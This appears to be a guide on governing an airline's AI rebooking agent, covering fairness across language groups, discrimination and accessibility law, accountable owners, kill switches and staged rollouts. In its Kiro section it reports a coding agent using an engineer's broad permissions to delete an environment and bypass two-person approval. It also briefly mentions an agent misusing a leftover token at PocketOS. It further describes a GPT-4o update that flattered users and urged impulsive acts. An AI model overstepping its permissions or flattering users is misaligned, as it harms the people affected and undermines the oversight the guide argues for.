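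The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers combined predictions of health with predictions of cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. A hospital that had accepted the bias because the system was useful overall would have been tolerating a problem its supplier could largely fix. New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

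Unlike the cancer example, this case involved a limited number of places, so admitting more Black patients to the programme could mean admitting fewer white ones. Some loss to the better-served group may therefore have been unavoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody, but they don't rule out a loss that is necessary to improve another group's outcomes.

### When offsetting is easier to defend

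For most product decisions, a rule against making any group worse off would be too strict. If a new screen saves most passengers five minutes but slows a few down by 20 seconds, the airline can reasonably release it. The case for release is stronger if those few can go back to the old screen, or if they chose the new one knowing it might be slower for them.

Offsetting is much harder to defend when the loss is serious or permanent, as when someone loses a welfare payment. The harm an error does also depends on how the system is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when police use facial recognition to look for suspects, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When the authorities use it to check visa compliance, a missed match could contribute to a deportation.

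Whether people can get help elsewhere also matters. A passenger the agent fails to help can phone the airline, but that is little use if the wait is three hours or nobody there speaks their language. When an essential service has only one provider, people may have no alternative, in which case their agreement to the terms means very little.

A company can sometimes use the gains from a release to compensate the people it serves poorly, but the amounts may be small. Releasing the agent to everyone would save the airline $860 per 1,000 complicated trips compared with the workflow. Split among the 45 minority passengers whose cases the agent leaves unresolved, the savings would come to about $19 each, which isn't enough for a hotel room.

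The stakes also affect how much evidence the airline needs before it acts. Fan and Wang argue that the cost of intervening, the danger of delay and how easily the action can be reversed should help determine when a gap justifies a response. A 15-point loss with a wide interval might justify only further testing if it concerned seat preferences, but waiting for a narrower interval would be reckless if it concerned passengers' medication.

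### Discrimination law in Europe and the United States

In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For services sold to the public, EU directives apply this test to racial or ethnic origin and to sex. The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to more characteristics, including disability, age and religion.

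Neither list includes language, but language often correlates with ethnic or national origin, so passengers could argue that an agent that works badly in Thai disadvantages Thai people. If the airline had released the agent to everyone, its own figures could be evidence against it. Resolving more cases is a legitimate aim, but the airline would struggle to show that the loss to the minority was necessary, because the mixed release achieves that aim without it.

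The mixed release also carries legal risks. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but within easy reach in other districts. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise the company would have to show that the practice was necessary and that its disadvantages, including the stigma for everyone living there, were not disproportionate. An airline that sorted passengers by ethnicity or passport would take a similar risk. In the UK, a company can't justify direct race discrimination by pointing to good results.

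Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. The Act does not specify how large a difference is acceptable.

The US equivalent is called disparate impact. Its clearest basis is in employment law, where an employer must show that a practice with a disproportionate effect on a protected group is job-related and necessary. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The federal statute on discrimination by airlines covers characteristics such as race, national origin and sex but does not mention disparate impact, so a claim about the agent's results in Thai would be much harder than in Europe.

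Federal policy has also turned against such claims. An executive order of April 2025 sought to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Neither step repealed the employment statute, which only Congress can do, and individuals can still sue under it. But a company is now less likely to face a federal investigation over uneven results alone.

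The airline could usually avoid a discrimination claim by withdrawing the agent from everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that US courts have repeatedly accepted this kind of remedy, known as levelling down, while EU law is more complicated. Levelling down can be lawful and still be unfair to the people who asked for a remedy. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black residents. The closure applied to everyone equally, but it was obviously insulting to Black residents.

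### Accessibility duties

Disabled passengers have stronger legal protection, because much of that protection concerns whether they can use the service at all. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 and covers passenger airlines' websites, apps and electronic ticketing. Users must be able to perceive, operate and understand these services, including with assistive technology such as screen readers. The Act allows exceptions, for example where compliance would be a disproportionate burden, but it has no exception for services with a good average success rate.

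The UK's Equality Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to plan for them before anyone complains. In the United States, Department of Transportation rules require the main websites of larger airlines to meet level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0. The 2025 order on disparate impact did not repeal the airline rules.

Suppose that the agent resolves 90% of all trips, but a screen reader can't announce the 30-second countdown before the agent pays. Blind passengers may be too few to change the 90%, but the airline could still be breaking the law. Sending them to the workflow would help in the meantime if the workflow is accessible, but it probably wouldn't excuse leaving the countdown unrepaired, since the agent would be part of the website or app that the law covers. The repair may be as simple as announcing the countdown aloud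 and letting passengers extend it, so the airline should do it before releasing the agent to anyone.

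## Naming who answers for the agent after release

The airline has now promised that, after launch, the agent will reach a set result in other languages by a deadline, its fare limit will keep working, and staff will take over the cases it leaves unresolved. The third release condition is that named people answer for these promises for as long as the agent runs. The most important of these people is the owner, who has the authority to change the agent or switch it off.

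### The company stays liable

Naming an owner does not usually shift legal liability from the company to that person. The best-known case involves another airline, Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

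In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The chatbot had only given information, and an airline whose agent bought the wrong ticket would probably have an even weaker defence, because the agent would have been using powers the airline gave it.

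In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. It also lets customers cancel the result of a mistake they made while dealing with a company's software if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must act promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy private data, but not for purely financial losses such as a wasted fare.

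Liability gives a company a reason to prevent mistakes, but it does not determine which employee is responsible for preventing them. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund. An employee responsible for the chatbot could have corrected the answer, paid Moffatt a few hundred dollars and looked for other passengers who had received the same advice.

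### Why a team or committee is not enough

When a whole team is responsible for an agent, each member can reasonably assume that someone else is reading the complaints. A committee that meets once a month is also too slow to oversee an agent that buys tickets every night.

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for concentrating responsibility. It describes an AI system that proposes changes to WhatsApp's code. For two kinds of fix, a dedicated group reviewed the proposals, and WhatsApp adopted 83% and 87% of those that people had left unedited. For a third kind, the proposals went to code owners throughout the organisation, who ignored more of them, and WhatsApp adopted 31% of the unedited ones. The fixes differed in difficulty, and the system resubmitted ignored proposals, which lowered the third figure further. Because the dedicated reviewers were also a group,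 the comparison does not show that one person does better than a small team.

Mao and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed about what their approval meant. Some accepted AI-written changes as if they were not liable for them, while others assumed they would answer for every later consequence. Naming an owner would clear up that confusion only if the company also wrote down what the owner answers for.

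The available surveys ask which department is responsible for agents, so it is hard to say how many agents in use have a named owner. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that asked who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can reach. Security was chosen by 28% of respondents, development or engineering by 21%, IT by 19% and the team that manages identities by 9%. Another 9% reported no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 15% of the 228 respondents were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. These figures don't support the article's full headline, which claims that nobody knows who owns agent access at most companies. But someone who answers "security" may not be able to name a person there, so the share of agents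 with a named owner could be far lower than the survey suggests.

Some agents are missing from the company's records. In a separate survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Each may have had an employee looking after it, but the company could not have held that person responsible for an agent it didn't know about. Vendors of security products for agents paid for both surveys, so the results may exaggerate the problem.

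### What an owner needs

The owner needs the authority to switch the agent off without asking permission. If the head of sales has to agree first, the head of sales is the real owner. The switch also has to work. *Launch readiness*, a practitioner's guide to releasing agents, requires a way to disable an agent without changing its code, and a record of who tested it and when. Many organisations seem unsure that their controls would work. In the survey that Baron reports, only 29% were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

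A budget matters almost as much, because the owner has to pay for repeated testing, refunds and the staff who handle unresolved cases. An owner who must ask another department to fund each of these will tend to put off the ones nobody is complaining about.

The owner should also see the results directly, including complaints, wrong purchases and success rates for each group of passengers. A monthly summary from the developers is a poor substitute, since they decide what goes into it.

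A deputy needs the same authority as the owner, because flights get cancelled while the owner is asleep or on holiday. The deputy should run the agent for a week now and then to check that they have the right passwords.

Succession is easy to neglect because it matters only when the owner leaves. *Launch readiness* asks for the name of the first person to contact in that case. Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, requires a human sponsor for each agent and can pass the role to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the company. (Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrator, so its sponsor is closer to the owner described here.) Automatic transfer prevents a vacancy, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. The airline should therefore treat the transfer as temporary and give the new owner perhaps a month to review the results and accept the role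 in writing. If nobody accepts, the airline should switch the agent off.

The guide also requires an owner to sign before any agent launches, however good its test scores are. This makes ownership a minimum requirement, like the minimum test results.

### Who the owner should not be

Several other people are involved in running an agent, and a company can easily mistake one of them for the owner.

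| Role | Task | Why they are a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Develops and repairs the agent | May move to another project, and wants the agent to look good |
| Approver | Makes the release decision | Turns to the next product after the launch |
| On-call engineer | Responds to faults at any hour | Cannot decide on refunds or whether to keep the agent |
| Model supplier | Provides and updates the language model | Works for another company and does not know the passengers |

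The on-call engineer should still be able to stop the agent without waking the owner. The Cloud Security Alliance reports from another survey that organisations took hours or even days to detect and respond to security incidents involving agents, and searching for someone with permission to stop the agent would add to that delay. The airline should let only the owner or deputy switch the agent back on, because that requires judging whether the cause of the problem has gone.

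A small company may have to give one person two of these roles. If the builder is also the owner, somebody else should at least check the results.

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the company's production readiness review. Before a specialist reliability team takes over a service from its developers, it examines matters such as monitoring, emergency response, capacity and how the developers make changes. The team accepts responsibility only after the developers fix the problems it finds. The agent's owner at the airline should have the same right to refuse it if it is not ready. But Google's review covers whether a service will run reliably, so it would not reveal that the rebooking agent serves Thai speakers badly.

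### A charter that fits on one page

The owner and everyone around them need a common description of what the agent is for. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a June paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, propose a one-page agent charter with eight entries. For the rebooking agent, it might look like this (the details are invented):

| Entry | Rebooking agent |
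|---|---|
| Purpose | Rebook passengers on complicated trips after a cancellation |
| Users | Passengers who write in English, and others who choose the agent |
| Data sources | The booking, available seats and fare rules |
| Allowed actions | Search, hold seats, and buy tickets the passenger has authorised |
| Forbidden actions | Exceed the passenger's maximum fare, or give up the old seat before securing a new one |
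| Owner | A named manager in passenger services, with a named deputy |
| Success measures | Cases resolved, wrong purchases and waiting time for staff, for each group |
| Shutdown | Who can stop the agent, how, and what happens to held seats |

The paper's list does not include the deputy. The airline might also add the date of the next review, since an undated charter can go unreviewed for years. The entry on forbidden actions is probably the most useful, because the owner can check each prohibition against the software that enforces it. If only a sentence in the model's instructions enforces the maximum fare, the owner will have found a fault before launch.

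Koch and Wellbrock write that an agent is not ready for production if the company cannot describe what the agent may do, what it must never do, and how people can detect and correct its failures. They have not tested the charter in companies, and they present their whole framework as a proposal that needs validation.

One scheme divides responsibility among several owners. The business owner answers for redesigning the process and monitoring quality, the IT owner for connecting systems, a security owner for permissions, and management for the decision to expand. This division makes sense, since a customer-service manager cannot configure access to a payment system. The risk is that the scheme makes IT or security accountable for incidents and gives the business owner only a consulting role. If an airline's agent starts buying tickets to the wrong city, IT may find that every system is working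 normally. The airline needs to state that the business owner can stop the agent even when no technical fault has been found.

### Securing 12 staff-hours a day

The owner's largest regular cost may be the people who finish what the agent cannot. In the invented example, the agent fails to resolve 15% of complicated trips for passengers who write in English. Suppose there are 400 such cases a day, and each unresolved one takes an employee 12 minutes:

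$$400 \times 0.15 \times 12 \text{ minutes} = 720 \text{ minutes} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

Twelve hours a day is about 4,400 hours a year, or the work of two to three full-time employees. The fixed workflow would leave 41% of the same trips unresolved, which is 164 cases and about 33 hours of work a day. The airline may therefore plan to cut staff when it introduces the agent. Before release, the owner has to make sure that any cut leaves at least 12 hours of staff time a day for this work.

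Twelve hours of work also needs more than 12 hours of cover. If passengers can reach staff for 16 hours a day, one employee at a time would be busy for a fraction $\rho = 12/16 = 0.75$ of the shift. For cases that arrive at random and vary in length around an average of *s* minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 12 \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 36 \text{ minutes}$$

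With two employees on duty, the corresponding formula gives a wait of about two minutes. The second employee can answer other calls between cases, so the airline doesn't have to pay for 32 hours of rebooking work, but it needs someone who can pick up quickly. Cancellations come in clusters, so real waits would be longer than these estimates.

The single employee also has very little spare capacity. If a change to the model raises the unresolved share from 15% to 20%, staff receive 80 cases a day, which take 16 hours. The employee would then have no spare time, and the queue would tend to keep growing. A five-point fall in the success rate might look minor on a chart, so the owner should also watch the waiting time.

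### The work after launch

In the first weeks, the owner should look at results daily. Some of the usual measures are hard to interpret. Koch and Wellbrock point out that if staff rarely overrule an agent, the agent may be performing very well or the staff may have stopped checking. They suggest auditing a sample of cases to find out which. They also recommend measuring the time employees spend correcting the agent's work.

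Users' complaints should reach the owner. Huo and colleagues advise linking each report to the log of what the agent did in that case and prioritizing frequent or costly failures. If a passenger writes only that "the app booked the wrong thing", the owner can check the log to see whether the agent misread the request or the passenger chose the wrong date. The company has to keep the logs long enough to resolve disputes. *Launch readiness* sets a minimum of 30 days, but Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada lasted about 15 months from the chat to the ruling. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but an airline should not depend on its customers for evidence.

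Permissions tend to accumulate. A developer may give the agent access to hotel bookings for a trial and forget to remove it. In the survey that Baron reports, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, and a third did not know how often their organisation replaced agents' passwords and other credentials. At each review, the owner can remove any access the agent has not used since the last one.

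Some changes should trigger new tests without waiting for a scheduled review:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Every floor, on the full set of cases |
| Tools | The booking system changes its interface | Cases that use the tool, and the limits on it |
| Instructions | The airline rewrites its refund policy | Cases the policy affects, and a sample of the others |
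| Users | The airline offers the agent in Spanish | All results for the new group, including whether they notice errors |

A supplier may update a model without telling its customers. The airline can check for this by running, say, 100 fixed cases every night. A drop in the success rate from 85% to 70% would usually be obvious the next morning, but a drop to 83% could take weeks to distinguish from chance.

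Agents that learn from their own past work are harder to manage, because they can change without anyone editing them. Huo and colleagues call it an open question who audits such a change. To be cautious, the airline could let the agent propose new habits but not adopt them. The owner could then treat each batch as a change of instructions and test it before it takes effect.

### Retiring the agent

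Every agent will eventually become unnecessary or too unreliable to keep. *Launch readiness* calls for retiring an agent that fails two quarterly reviews in a row with no clear fix. This may be reasonable for a tool that summarises documents, but an agent that spends passengers' money could make bad purchases for up to six months under that rule. The airline should therefore switch the agent off at the first serious failure and use the two reviews to decide whether to bring it back.

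Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Agents that aren't decommissioned can keep their permissions and credentials after people stop using them. Another agent could then find a leftover access token and misuse it, much as the coding agent did at PocketOS.

To retire the rebooking agent, the owner would stop new cases, pass unfinished ones to staff, release any held seats and revoke the agent's credentials. The airline would keep the logs until passengers could no longer bring claims. It would also need staff for the cases the agent used to resolve, so the owner should agree on a fallback before launch.

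### Amazon's Kiro and the borrowed permissions

Amazon's Kiro outage shows why the owner has to review permissions. In December 2025, the coding agent was working on a problem in AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Citing a Financial Times report based on anonymous employees' accounts, Gizmodo writes that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer using it had unusually broad permissions. According to The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore had the engineer's access and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, bypassed the two-person approval.

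Amazon disputes much of the story. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denies that a second incident affected AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

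By both accounts, the engineer's access was too broad. Calling this user error doesn't establish who should have noticed, and neither account identifies anyone who had that job. An owner for Kiro's use in that part of AWS could have asked in advance what the agent could delete with each engineer's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the two-person rule had depended on how someone configured each engineer's account.

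Giving the agent its own identity would have helped, because Amazon could then have restricted the agent without restricting the engineer. In the survey that Baron reports, 36% of organisations gave agents dedicated identities, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity (respondents could choose several answers). Only 32% could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. An engineer may also be blamed for an agent's actions if the log records only the engineer's name.

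### Rules that attach responsibility to a person

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years because they rely on statistical models to set prices and approve loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators in April, replaced rules from 2011. It describes it as sound practice to name the individuals responsible for key activities throughout a model's life, including development, validation and monitoring. It warns of conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who check them. The checkers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A bank that buys a model from a vendor should still monitor it.

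This would be a good template for agents, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, later gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. One of the framework's six main considerations is who monitors an agent and who is accountable for its use. The framework bases risk on consequences, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. By that standard, the rebooking agent needs close supervision because it can spend money, even if its model is simple.

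UK financial regulation goes further by letting regulators punish individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had seriously disrupted service for customers, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to ensure that the bank managed the risks from its main IT supplier. An agent's owner is in a similar position with the company that supplies the model, because the owner can check the supplier's work but cannot control it.

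Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to make people "meaningfully accountable" by dividing duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and by settling responsibilities with outside suppliers. Because the duties can be divided among several groups, a company could follow the framework and still have no single person who can switch the agent off.

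### The owner as scapegoat

A company could appoint an owner mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

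The objection is strong because many companies could create such a role without meaning to. They might give the title to a junior product manager who can read the results but cannot delay a launch or pay for a second employee to answer the phones. Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as user error also places the fault close to the engineer, who may have had no say in how AWS assigned permissions.

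The usual reply is that authority must match responsibility. Koch and Wellbrock warn against using employees as "liability buffers" and list what a reviewer needs, including time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject an output. Without these, they write, the person is "formally responsible but practically powerless". An owner needs the same things on a larger scale. The UK rule on reasonable steps also helps, because it bases a manager's responsibility on what they could have done. If a supplier's model fails in a way that no sensible test would have caught, the owner should answer for a slow response but not for the failure itself.

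The owner's authority may exist only on paper, so the airline should test it. It could ask the owner to switch off the agent on an ordinary afternoon, without warning anyone, and see whether a more senior manager reverses the decision. It should also let the owner refuse the role, and treat a refusal as a reason to delay the release. If the owner asks for 12 staff-hours a day and gets six, the airline should record the request, the answer and who gave it, because that person then shares responsibility for the passengers left waiting.

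## Releasing in stages and recording the decision

The rebooking agent's test results come from prepared cases and recruited participants. In a staged release, a small share of real passengers use the agent first, and the airline expands the release only if the results meet targets set in advance. During the first stage, any fault the tests missed affects a few dozen cases a day instead of several hundred.

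### How often tested systems fail anyway

During 2026 the news site VentureBeat repeatedly surveyed companies about AI features that had passed internal tests and then failed in use. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had such a failure. The individual survey results fit that range poorly. The June results come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the July results from a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the August results from *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), and the October results from Kota (2026).

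| Survey | Who the percentage covers | Share reporting a failure | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | All 157 respondents | 50% | Failures that affected customers |
| July | All respondents | Just under 50% | Failures that affected customers |
| August | Those of 140 respondents whose companies test before release | 61% | Failures that affected customers |
| October | Respondents who test before release | 42% | Any failure that testing missed |

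In June, 8% of respondents said their companies ran no such tests, so the share among the rest was about 54%. In October, only about half of the failures reached customers, so the comparable figure would be near 21%. A fall from 61% to 21% in two months probably reflects differences in the questions and respondents more than better testing. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent companies in general. The surveys show that features commonly pass their tests and then fail, but they don't provide a reliable rate.

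They also describe companies rather than individual agents. If a company releases 20 features in a year and each has a 3% chance of failing, it has a 46% chance of at least one failure. A company can therefore be among the 42% even though nearly all of its features work.

### What each stage can reveal

Su and colleagues reviewed talks by practitioners, who increasingly used staged releases that begin with simple tasks and gradually give the agent more autonomy. The airline can begin with fewer passengers and fewer powers for the agent, but not with simple trips, because the workflow already handles those better. It should add passengers or powers separately, or it won't know which change caused a new problem.

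| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside the existing service | The agent's choices on real cancellations, crashes and running costs | Whether passengers understand the agent or give up |
| Staff use | Faults in holding seats, paying and handing over cases | How passengers phrase requests and which errors they miss |
| A small share of passengers | Abandoned bookings, complaints and results compared with the workflow | Very rare harms and the strain of a storm day |
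| Wider release | Rarer harms and results for small groups | Whether the agent still beats the workflow, unless some cases stay on it |

In the first stage, the agent receives real requests and records which flight it would choose, but it can't hold or buy anything. The existing menu form doesn't collect written requests, so the airline would have to take them from customer-service messages or add a text box. The agent also can't ask passengers questions, because they don't know it is there. Staff need to read the cases where the agent and the passenger chose different flights, because sometimes the passenger will have missed a better flight.

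Next, staff could use the agent to rebook passengers who phone, checking each booking before the purchase. GitLab, a developer-software company, follows a similar order. Its *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* suggest a trial with six internal users before a feature enters beta and another with six external users before general release. A trial with six people can reveal a confusing screen, but it has a 53% chance of missing a problem that affects one user in ten. For high-risk features, GitLab also requires at least 500 test cases aimed at the known risks, several sessions with at least ten external users each, and explicit approval from leadership.

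The third stage would give the agent 40 of the 400 complicated trips that English-writing passengers bring each day. The airline should choose the 40 at random and compare them with the cases that stay on the workflow. It also has to check whether the bookings are right. In June, 51% of VentureBeat's respondents monitored only whether their live agents were functioning, and 23% monitored whether the answers were correct. A ticket to the wrong city would pass the first kind of check because the purchase would produce no error message.

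After widening the release, the airline could keep 20 cases a day on the workflow. Otherwise, if the success rate falls in winter, it can't tell whether the agent has become worse or the trips have become harder.

### Who may widen the release, and what stops it

Each widening of the release is a new release decision, so the person or committee that approved the first stage should approve it too, with the owner's written agreement. Stopping the release should be easier, and the owner, the deputy or the on-call engineer can each do it alone, because a mistaken stop only sends passengers back to the workflow for a while.

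OpenAI also separates advice from approval. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because leadership can overrule the advisers, the record needs to include both their recommendation and the final decision.

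Software can enforce a stop faster than a person can, but it is less suited to approving a wider release, because it checks only the measures someone has given it. Companies may be growing more cautious about a related decision, whether to let agents change live systems based on automated test results alone. Plumb reports that the share of respondents at agent-using companies who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the rise may reflect who answered.

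The airline should write its stop rules before each stage. Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen, such as a purchase the passenger did not approve, a charge above the maximum fare, or any action after a stop command. Other rules depend on a rate and need enough cases to avoid false alarms. The agent normally leaves 15% of these trips unresolved, or about six a day out of 40. A rule to stop at ten unresolved cases in one day would give a false alarm about once every 15 days. A weekly rule to stop at 56 unresolved cases out of 280, or 20%, would give one in only about 1% of weeks. If the true share rose to 25%, the weekly rule would almost certainly detect it within a week.

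### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

Suppose the agent completes *n* cases with no serious error, meaning one that leaves a passenger without a usable seat or permanently out of pocket. If the true rate of such errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

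After 300 clean cases, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases, which is 75 days at 40 cases a day.

A single serious error raises the limit to about 4.74/*n*, so the airline would need about 4,740 cases, or 119 days. Even an agent with a true serious error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. The airline should therefore decide beforehand whether a serious error ends the stage or extends it once the cause has been fixed.

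The calculation also assumes that the airline finds every serious error. If it finds only half of them, 3,000 cases with no known serious errors support a limit of 0.2%. To find more of them, staff could compare each ticket with the passenger's request and phone a sample of passengers after their flights. Huo and colleagues advise keeping an agent's logs for at least as long as the planned rollout, which lets staff investigate problems discovered late.

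The limit applies only to the version and the conditions the airline has observed. If the supplier replaces the model, the count should start again. If only 300 of the 3,000 cases fall on storm days, the limit for storm days is 1%.

While the airline waits, 40 passengers a day get the agent and the other 360 use the workflow, which resolves 59% of their cases instead of 85%. That leaves about 94 more cases unresolved each day, or roughly 7,000 over the 75 days. The airline could reduce this number by expanding the release in steps. After 15 days it would have 600 cases without a serious error, and an upper limit of 0.5% on the serious error rate. If it then moved to 120 cases a day, it would reach 3,000 cases on day 35. During the second step the airline would resolve about 21 more cases a day, but the evidence would still be consistent with up to 0.6 serious errors a day.

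That may well be a good trade if staff can quickly find and repair the errors, but it is riskier if errors take a long time to emerge. If passengers discover a wrong date three days after purchase, the agent will have handled another 120 cases at 40 a day, or 1,200 at 400 a day. The airline should choose its plan before the agent handles its first case, because two weeks without a reported error will make the faster plan look safer than it is.

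### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A small trial can also miss a common problem if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI was updating a chatbot rather than releasing an agent, but it faced the same kind of release decision.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

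Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk, but its release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to launch.

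The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and it later said the launch was "the wrong call".

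The user trial resembled the airline's third stage, but it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like an agreeable answer. A longer trial with the same measures might have looked just as good. The airline would make a similar mistake if it judged its small release by satisfaction scores, because a passenger who reads "Your trip is rebooked" may give the agent five stars and discover two days later that the date is wrong.

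OpenAI said it would start treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harms by malicious users. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

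If a tester reports unease in writing, a reasonable rule might be to delay the launch for a week while someone turns the concern into a test. At OpenAI, the test could have been to give the model a set of bad plans and count how many it praised. Letting any tester's vague unease veto a release would be too strict, since a new version often feels odd just because it is different.

The airline would also find its decision harder to reverse. Restoring an old model changes what a chatbot or an agent does next, but it doesn't refund the tickets the agent has already bought.

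### How conditions wear away

Under pressure to launch, people tend to make exceptions that seem reasonable at the time and seldom abolish a release condition openly. The record should contain enough detail for someone outside the team to notice these exceptions.

A deadline usually reduces the amount of evidence collected before a release. Suppose the airline has advertised the agent for the summer and wants to widen the release after 30 days without a serious error. It then has 1,200 cases, which support a limit of 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Reporting "no serious errors so far" would be true but misleading. If the record lists both the planned and actual number of cases, readers can see the shortfall. A signature dated before the test results also suggests that the decision was made to meet the deadline.

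A waiver lets a release go ahead even though it has not met a requirement. This can be sensible for a minor requirement, such as a response-time target while a supplier repairs a fault. But if the waiver has no end date, nobody has to consider the requirement again. The record will then show a blank expiry date, or the same reason copied from one renewal to the next. The airline could have the software return the agent to the previous stage when a waiver expires, unless someone signs a new one. It should not allow waivers for the minimum standards, because that would let good results elsewhere make up for failing one.

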